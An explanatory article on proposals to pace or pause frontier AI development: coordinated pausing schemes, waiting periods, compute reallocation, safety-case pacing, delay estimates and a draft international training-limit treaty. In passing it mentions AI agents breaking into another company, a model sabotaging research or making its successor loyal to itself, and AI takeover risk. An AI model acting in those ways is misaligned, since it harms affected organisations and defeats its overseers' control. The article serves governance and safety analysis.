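# Coordinated pauses and collective reserves for frontier AI development

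## What a coordinated pause and a collective reserve are

A coordinated pause is a halt to specified AI work that several parties observe under a shared rule. The parties may be companies or governments, and the pause may cover anything from all training of large models to one use of one new model. A collective reserve is a stock of resources that several parties set aside for an emergency and draw on under shared rules. An AI reserve could hold computing power, software tools, money or the promised time of specialists. Both respond to the worry that frontier developers, the companies or state bodies training models at or near the highest capability yet reached, will build systems faster than anyone learns to control them or cope with their effects.

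Every pause needs a trigger, which is the event, measurement or decision that starts it, and a condition for loosening or ending it. A reserve needs a release rule that sets who may open it, when, for whom, in what amount and on what terms. The stock can be physical or earmarked. A data centre that a group of governments built and kept free for emergencies would be a physical stock. If a cloud company promised to free up ten thousand of its chips within a day of a request, that would be an earmarked stock, since the company would keep the chips and earn money from them until then.

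Pacing is milder than a pause. It slows the growth of frontier capabilities without halting it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth likens pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless someone can switch it off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, similarly argued for slower capability gains and added that progress "will still seem fast".

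The choice of word reflects a real disagreement. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) quotes him on this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and disagrees. Lifland argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and that negotiators should then seek an international slowdown. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and someone who expects to need only a little more time has less reason to want a full stop.

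### How developers make a frontier model

What a pause can halt depends on how developers build a model. They begin with pre-training, in which they run a very large body of text and other data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They keep adjusting the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, when a model acquires its foundational capabilities.

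After pre-training, the developer trains the network further on smaller, selected datasets and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a person or a scoring program rewards the better attempts. This post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that can work alone for hours. The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, attributes most of the new capabilities of 2026 to larger post-training runs on older computing clusters. If he is right, a pause on pre-training alone would not have stopped most of that year's progress.

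The company then uses the model internally. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, write that AI companies appear to do this with their best models for weeks to months before the public gets them. Some of this use is for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable. When AI models do a growing share of that research, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and it can range from partial help to full automation. Finally, the company releases the model by giving customers access or publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

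All of this consumes compute, the processing power that training or running a model requires. Engineers count a training run's total in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. For the usual designs, a rule of thumb gives the compute of pre-training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. With 10^11 weights and 10^13 tokens the total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in about seventeen days, and one thousand would need nearly six months. The total is the same either way. Proposals for a training ceiling, an upper limit on the compute that may go into one model, therefore tend to state it in FLOP and leave the number of chips and days open. The formula leaves out post-training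 and internal use, so a ceiling has to say whether it counts them.

A pause could stop work at any of these stages. Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 affected two of them. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also began to test a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety and security research with the new model may go ahead in those two weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and small-scale internal research and development continued through the pre-training delay. The same article describes Amodei's proposals for legislation,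 which include separate risk assessments for the start of training, the start of internal use and general release.

### Measures that resemble a pause or a reserve

Anthropic's delay is a one-company pause. It doesn't bind rivals, the company can end it at any time, and it is hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by one software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see when training starts. The developer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors may find that good enough. A rival deciding whether to idle its own machines would want verification, a way to check that the other parties are keeping to the agreement.

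A release delay restricts even less. *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. During such a delay, the company can still use the model, including to build the next one. Fist and Khan warn that if progress accelerates, the gap between what companies have and what the public has could become a large imbalance of power.

A permanent ban, at the other extreme, has no condition for ending. The best-known call for a prohibition does include such conditions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed it when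 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. People expect paused work to resume once the stated conditions hold, whereas this prohibition keeps the work forbidden by default, and no test of a model can settle whether its conditions are met.

Export controls slow AI development in other countries. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 without China's agreement, and American developers carried on as before. Controls can still affect a later pause. Fist and Khan list a longer American lead as a useful preparation, since it would give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research. Lifland replies, in effect, that the lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks necessary.

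A public computing programme becomes a reserve only if somebody has the right to interrupt normal use of its machines in an emergency and there is a rule for deciding who gets them. That right is necessary because the programme's regular users need the machines all year round. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, serves academic researchers who could not otherwise afford the computing power it provides.

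### Why act together, and why in advance

A developer may prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to go first, because a rival could use the time to take its customers or its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported an emerging consensus among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Governments have the same fear about other governments. A shared rule changes this only if each party believes the others will keep it, a problem game theorists have long studied.

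Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces that the situation has become so dangerous that no one at a frontier laboratory can rationally continue capabilities research, whatever the others do. He adds that each person or company that stops makes it easier for the rest to stop. He grants that his argument depends on how great the danger is, and that coordination would be far better. Mowshowitz does not go as far as Irving, though he was less sure of his own position than he had been two weeks earlier. The case for coordination therefore rests partly on an estimate of risk, because a company that sees less danger will want stronger guarantees about its rivals before it gives anything up.

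Timing is the other difficulty. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, says the time for a slowdown had not yet come, but expects that arranging one would take so long that starting only then would be too late. Assembling help also takes time. Anthropic moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work over a period of months and was still transferring more than a hundred others, Mynavi News reports. Anthropic had full authority over its own staff and no emergency under way. A reserve settles in advance whose engineers and chips to use and who will pay. Several companies and governments that had to agree on all this in the middle of a crisis could expect to take longer than Anthropic did.

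### From the 2023 open letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute brought the idea of a pause to a wide public in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories did not pause, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, and developers have since built substantially more powerful systems.

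The letter's pause had a fixed start and length, regardless of what tests of a model found. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) note that calls for a moratorium were not linked to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, although respondents could have had different thresholds for "sufficiently dangerous" in mind.

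On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They named no trigger, ceiling or date, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they called for neither a stop nor a pause.

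*Pacing the Frontier*, a launch-day copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By September there were 1,386 signatories. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported supportive replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies were unevenly represented. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz also found xAI conspicuously missing.

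Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because the request was narrow enough that they didn't have to believe the time to slow down had come. The signatories' comments on the site support this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one. The signatories disagree as much about who should act. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Dylan Moore of OpenAI does not want the United States to slow down while its competitors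 advance. The list is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that they agree on how to use it.

Politicians soon asked for more than the signatories had. Senator Bernie Sanders described the statement as a call for "a pause button" and demanded, in a letter that Mowshowitz reprints, that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development at once. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter urging the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Days later, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace, within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reported that the Democrats' midterm victories could revive efforts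 to write AI safety rules, but that President Trump opposed broad restrictions.

### Why older reserves are relevant

In her comment on the statement, Dawn Song of Meta wrote that a pacing mechanism resembles critical infrastructure, which people must research, test and build before they need it. AI companies have little experience of building one together, since Anthropic and OpenAI each decided alone on the delays and pauses they announced in 2026. Governments have much more experience with shared reserves and stockpiles. Industrial countries have held emergency oil stocks under a common agreement since the 1970s, and governments have also pooled or stockpiled medicines, food, metals, currency and nuclear fuel.

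The people who ran these systems had to decide what counted as an emergency while the facts were still in dispute, and who should receive supplies first. They had to deal with free riders, who held little themselves and counted on the stocks of others. They also faced neglect, because a reserve that nobody has used for ten years is easy to cut from a budget. The parties to an AI pause would face most of the same problems. They would have to agree on a trigger, share a burden that falls unevenly, and keep the arrangement in working order through years without an emergency.

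Oil reserves are a closer comparison for an AI reserve than for a pause. An oil reserve adds supply during a shortage, and inspectors can measure how much oil is in a tank. A pause requires its parties to forgo profitable work that they could do in secret. The history of oil stockholding is therefore more useful for designing triggers, burden-sharing and upkeep than for detecting a secret training run.

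## Ways for developers to slow down together, and how much time each buys

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack plans that its supporters don't back, and supporters promise benefits that may never come. Several fairly detailed designs already existed by then, however. They differ mainly in what a developer has to give up: training after a failed test, the use of its newest model in research, part of its computing power, or the freedom to proceed without first showing that doing so is safe.

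### Pausing when a model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme based on evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which test whether a model can, for example, find weaknesses in software, manipulate people or help to develop a biological weapon. Ideally, every frontier model would undergo them. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, postpones scheduled training runs and stops work on similar models. It also stops deploying the model, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and publishes no related research. Participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private, because nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are free to download.

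The developer then notifies the other developers directly, in public or through a third party such as an auditor. The others pause their own similar work in case the same capability emerges there. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the failed model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. An outside body should probably oversee this. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it higher than the danger threshold, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed.

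The proposal leaves open how badly a model must do to fail, and which other models count as similar. Suppose a model fails because it can break into banking software. A rival whose model is the same size but was trained on different data would have to stop if similarity is judged by size, but not if it is judged by data. Companies could argue about this for weeks while development continues.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who tests the models and who can hold developers to a pause.

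| Version | Who tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
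| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what companies already do, but Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version. A developer could withhold bad results or, intentionally or not, test its models in a way that keeps them below the threshold for a pause. A contract adds penalties, but a company can pay them and continue development. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign such a contract, which might also break antitrust law.

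"Coordinated Pausing" favours a mutual auditor as close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company, and its access to the models would let it check, at least partly, whether a company had really stopped. In 2023 the paper considered only ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, able to do the job. Such an auditor would hold a lot of power over companies that might lose billions of dollars in a pause. Using several auditors would spread that power, but then a model that failed any one auditor's test would stop every company, and a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

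Under a legal duty, a regulator could order developers to pause without their consent. The pause would still depend on the tests, which have two weaknesses whoever the auditor is. A model may already be so dangerous by the time it fails a test that stopping its training is not enough. Testers also have to coax a model into dangerous behaviour to find out whether it is capable of it. Alaga and Schuett compare this to gain-of-function research, where scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident were being tested at OpenAI at the time, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

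### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei proposed a broader plan in September 2026. It begins with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. He cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come in that order.

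He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He writes that if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and they used it to work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A year or two is therefore a useful benchmark for the measures below.

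Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI then matched the commitment. Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's commitment but says that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from steps to legislation and set out five principles:

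- Companies would assess each new frontier model's risks at the start of training, internal use and release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers that they license, would test and audit the models. Officials could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
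- A much more capable model would have to sit out a waiting period before its developer could use it to improve later ones.
- Once a model reached a set level of capability, authorities could stop its training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and a company that met it would still be liable for harm it caused by not taking reasonable care.

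Mowshowitz agrees about the states and liability. He doubts that the risk reports and audits would constrain companies, because he can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the evaluators. He expects officials to face disputed judgement calls whenever they consider blocking a model, but he would rather leave those calls to a government than to the company that profits from the decision.

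### Waiting periods

AI models have helped build their successors for years, for instance by writing code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without anyone understanding the result. A waiting period separates the two cases by keeping each new model out of capabilities research for a while. According to Mynavi News, it is meant to give human researchers time to study the model.

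Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reproduces the proposal in full. The law would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The wait would apply only to using models with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Under that wording, a company could sell the new model from the first day, use it for safety research, and continue capabilities research with its older models. Anthropic's own 14-day trial also exempts safety and security work, if the company has found the model safe to use internally.

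Others want much longer waits. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, suggested that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then often get a model before its developer could use it for AI research, and society would have more time to react. A long wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own ends.

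Because older models stay in use, a wait does not stop research for its full length. A simple calculation gives a feel for the cost. Suppose that the speed of progress, v, depends only on which model the researchers use, and that they must always use the model they had w days ago. As long as w is short compared with the time in which v doubles, the extra time needed to reach a given capability is roughly

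delay ≈ w × ln(v_end / v_start)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the two speeds are those at the beginning of the period and at the target. If research becomes 2.7 times as fast along the way, the delay equals the wait. If it becomes 7.4 times as fast, the delay is twice the wait. If AI does nothing to speed up research, the ratio is 1 and the wait costs nothing. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage here, because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have little reason to oppose the rule.

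Häggström finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Even if Anthropic will release six more generations of models before it can no longer stop its AI, and nothing progresses during each wait, he counts only 84 days of delay in total. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get. Amodei's reluctance is easier to understand given his belief that Anthropic can build AI safely and that falling behind would itself be dangerous.

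Enforcement depends on distinguishing capabilities research from everything else. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic makes this distinction itself. Under a law, auditors would have to look at what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could do this with some practice, and would drop the exemption for safety work if companies exploited it.

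### Moving compute away from capabilities research

A frontier developer divides its chips among training, experiments, customers and checks for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their chips and then reduce the share used to make models more capable.

They begin with disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, recording details such as who ran it, for how long, with which model, and whether the output feeds into training. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would verify the published totals. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with a made-up company (the rounded shares do not quite add up to 100):

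| Use of compute | Before | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute in this example goes to paying customers, which reduces the financial loss, though developers could also keep some in reserve for emergencies. The disclosure would be useful under almost any other scheme, because without it a company could obey a waiting period on the machines auditors know about and break it on the rest.

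Deciding which jobs count as capabilities work is the hard part. Larsen and Dean count any job that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit they have no crisp definition. The earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project tried to avoid the question by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. Companies would have to spend, say, 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company that slipped capabilities research into the published part would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. But safety researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's production code for fear of leaking it, which would make their work less useful. The group would start with about 5 per cent and raise the share as it learned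 what worked.

A developer could also get around the rule by having a friendly company use its model to generate training data and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. If the share of compute reserved for customers rose to 100 per cent, the rule would amount to a pause, since no compute would be left for training. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might generate a stock of training data before the rule took effect.

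Cutting compute slows progress less than the size of the cut might suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. If the share of a company's compute spent on research falls from 64 to 15 per cent, the company keeps less than a quarter of its former research compute, but that is only about two halvings, and a growing supply of chips would make up some of the loss.

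The Institute for Progress would make reallocation conditional on risk. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what level. The government would encourage a company to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, only when the company crossed that threshold. This rule spares companies from reallocating while the danger is low, but somebody has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

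### Pacing by safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes how safety cases could set the pace of development. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were unconvinced, the company would halt development until it had met their concerns. Amodei's fifth principle is similar. Lifland and a co-author report in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking the internal use of risky models to moving compute.

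The AI Futures Project published Westover's article on its blog, but it has also defended the idea well. In August it argued that a well-run system of risk limits would be better than a fixed cap on compute. A cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the models can contribute more to safety research. A risk limit also allows a more precise response. If a developer catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the developer should withdraw that model, not just proceed more slowly with it. A company that has to keep its risk down also has a reason to choose designs that cost more but are easier to monitor.

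The group's worked example shows how far such a limit might be from ordinary safety standards. It supposes that three companies take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and that regulation can hold the total chance of an AI takeover to 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. That makes 54 company-months. If r is the risk that each company runs in each month, then

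(1 − r)^54 = 0.6

and r comes to a little under 1 per cent. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about its inputs, and assessors would have to estimate r for systems that nobody has yet built.

Westover doubts they can. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Regulators could also treat a company they disliked more harshly, or hold everyone back for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

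Other objections would apply even if auditors never made mistakes. A thief could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before the company asked to deploy one. Rivals and foreign governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now has already given something up. Westover also compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge. He would rather start with a six-month wait before new models may assist AI research, or a strict limit on research compute, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to brake when necessary.

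So the disagreement is largely about timing. The August proposal already warned that risk limits would take more preparation and that companies would pressure the assessors. Auditing compute caps takes judgement too, but misclassifying a few jobs shifts the total by only a point or two, whereas accepting one bad safety case may let a dangerous model through. This favours compute caps, the cruder rule, until the assessments improve. Amodei's package doesn't require choosing between the two, because his waiting period would apply however good a company's safety case was.

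### What the delay estimates say

Nearly all the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean work. The group uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. It uses "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI takes over that research and AI capabilities come to exceed those of human experts.

| Measure | Assumed use | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | From January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
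| Waiting period of 14 days | Throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks to the same two points |
| Six-week delay to pre-training | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | From January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

The figures for the 14-day wait come from the simple formula above, assuming research becomes 2.7 and 7.4 times as fast. Both waiting-period estimates make favorable assumptions about the real proposals. Lifland calls it generous to apply the longer wait to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. Anthropic has called its 14-day wait an experiment and has not promised to keep it up throughout takeoff.

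The six-week delay, which made the headlines, buys the least time of any measure in the table. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei called it "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing it with a competitor's lead, whereas Lifland considers how much it delays dangerous capabilities, whose arrival depends on all the experiments and improvements that continue while one training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

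A compute cap delays development more than a waiting period because it cuts training and experiments from the first day, while a waiting period removes only the extra help that the newest model would have given. The gap in the table also reflects the length of the waits. Lifland and his co-author do not specify the length of the wait in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They rate caps as similar to waits or slightly better, and would ideally use both, because the cap would slow development at once and the wait would matter more as models improved.

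All these numbers depend on how much AI will accelerate research, which nobody knows. At Anthropic's invitation, METR estimated that the company's capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR attributed most of the increase to AI, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might limit further acceleration. Outsiders therefore can't check the assumption that matters most for a waiting period. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. Members of the group also disagree about when AI will fully automate coding, and their median dates range from 2027 to 2030.

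The forecasters are also advocates. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, and the estimates suit that view, since they show small delays from Anthropic's own measures and a large one from the group's preferred cap. The ordering is still plausible, because a cap on most of a company's research compute should slow it down more than losing access to its newest model for two weeks would. The one-year estimate deserves less trust until people with other views about AI progress have run the same calculation.

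Taken at face value, the 60 to 90 day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and the cap only just reaches the lower end. American companies acting alone may not be able to slow down by much more than a year. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 if they could not learn from American models and methods. It expects limits on compute or on the use of AI in research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and thinks an international agreement could provide years of extra time, potentially decades.

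## Agreements between governments to limit training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a long halt to frontier AI development has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too but nobody else did, developers elsewhere would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. They want to keep anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can do it safely, which they think could take decades.

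Other plans would stop training for a few years or require permission for it. All of them rely on controlling compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote out a full agreement, article by article, and describe its numbers as best guesses. It sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
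|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance notice, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited, including for models that predate the agreement |

Before a run in the monitored band, the host country would have to show officials the training code and data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could halt training if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, and could grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for work such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology.

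The ceiling is below the amount of compute some developers had already used in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous either, so they chose a low figure. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

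The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. Many have public weights, so governments can't recall them, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable. If post-training is as important as Hammond thinks, this limit may matter as much as the main ceiling.

These limits would be hard to enforce if governments didn't know where the chips were. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, while 16 H100s would need two years. The draft therefore requires countries to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and to move it into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors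 would track new chips from the factory to their destination.

The 120 days look optimistic. Under the timeline in an appendix to the same draft, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, but the smallest ones only in the second year. Small clusters take longer to reach the ceiling, which makes this delay less serious. A hundred H100s would need about 117 days, and authorities would register clusters of that size by day 100.

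The most unusual part of the draft restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The boundary would also be hard to draw, since a better way to train a medical model might also work for a general one.

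A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would run the system and answer to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. In an emergency, the director-general could change the training limits immediately, but the change would last only thirty days unless the council agreed to extend it. Each council member would have a veto, which would make the limits hard to loosen under political pressure but also hard to tighten. Either country could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project.

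Governments could adopt these measures in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path, in which the United States and China start with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some tracking of chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports every year and notify each other before major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how data centres use their chips. The ceiling would take effect only in the fourth stage.

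A slow start would make limits on training less effective. In August 2025 the team did not think that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so the draft concentrates on training new ones. It warns that once models can substantially automate AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which would require more invasive monitoring. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress suggests that this point is near. A ceiling on training adopted in 2027 would not stop people from using any such models that already existed.

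### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters made most of the delay estimates in the previous section, published its own plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The plan is a story about what governments should do, and the group stresses that it does not expect them to do it. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI would have taken over AI research. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

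The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It argues that China might well accept because it shares some American fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The tie would also require the United States to give up its lead.

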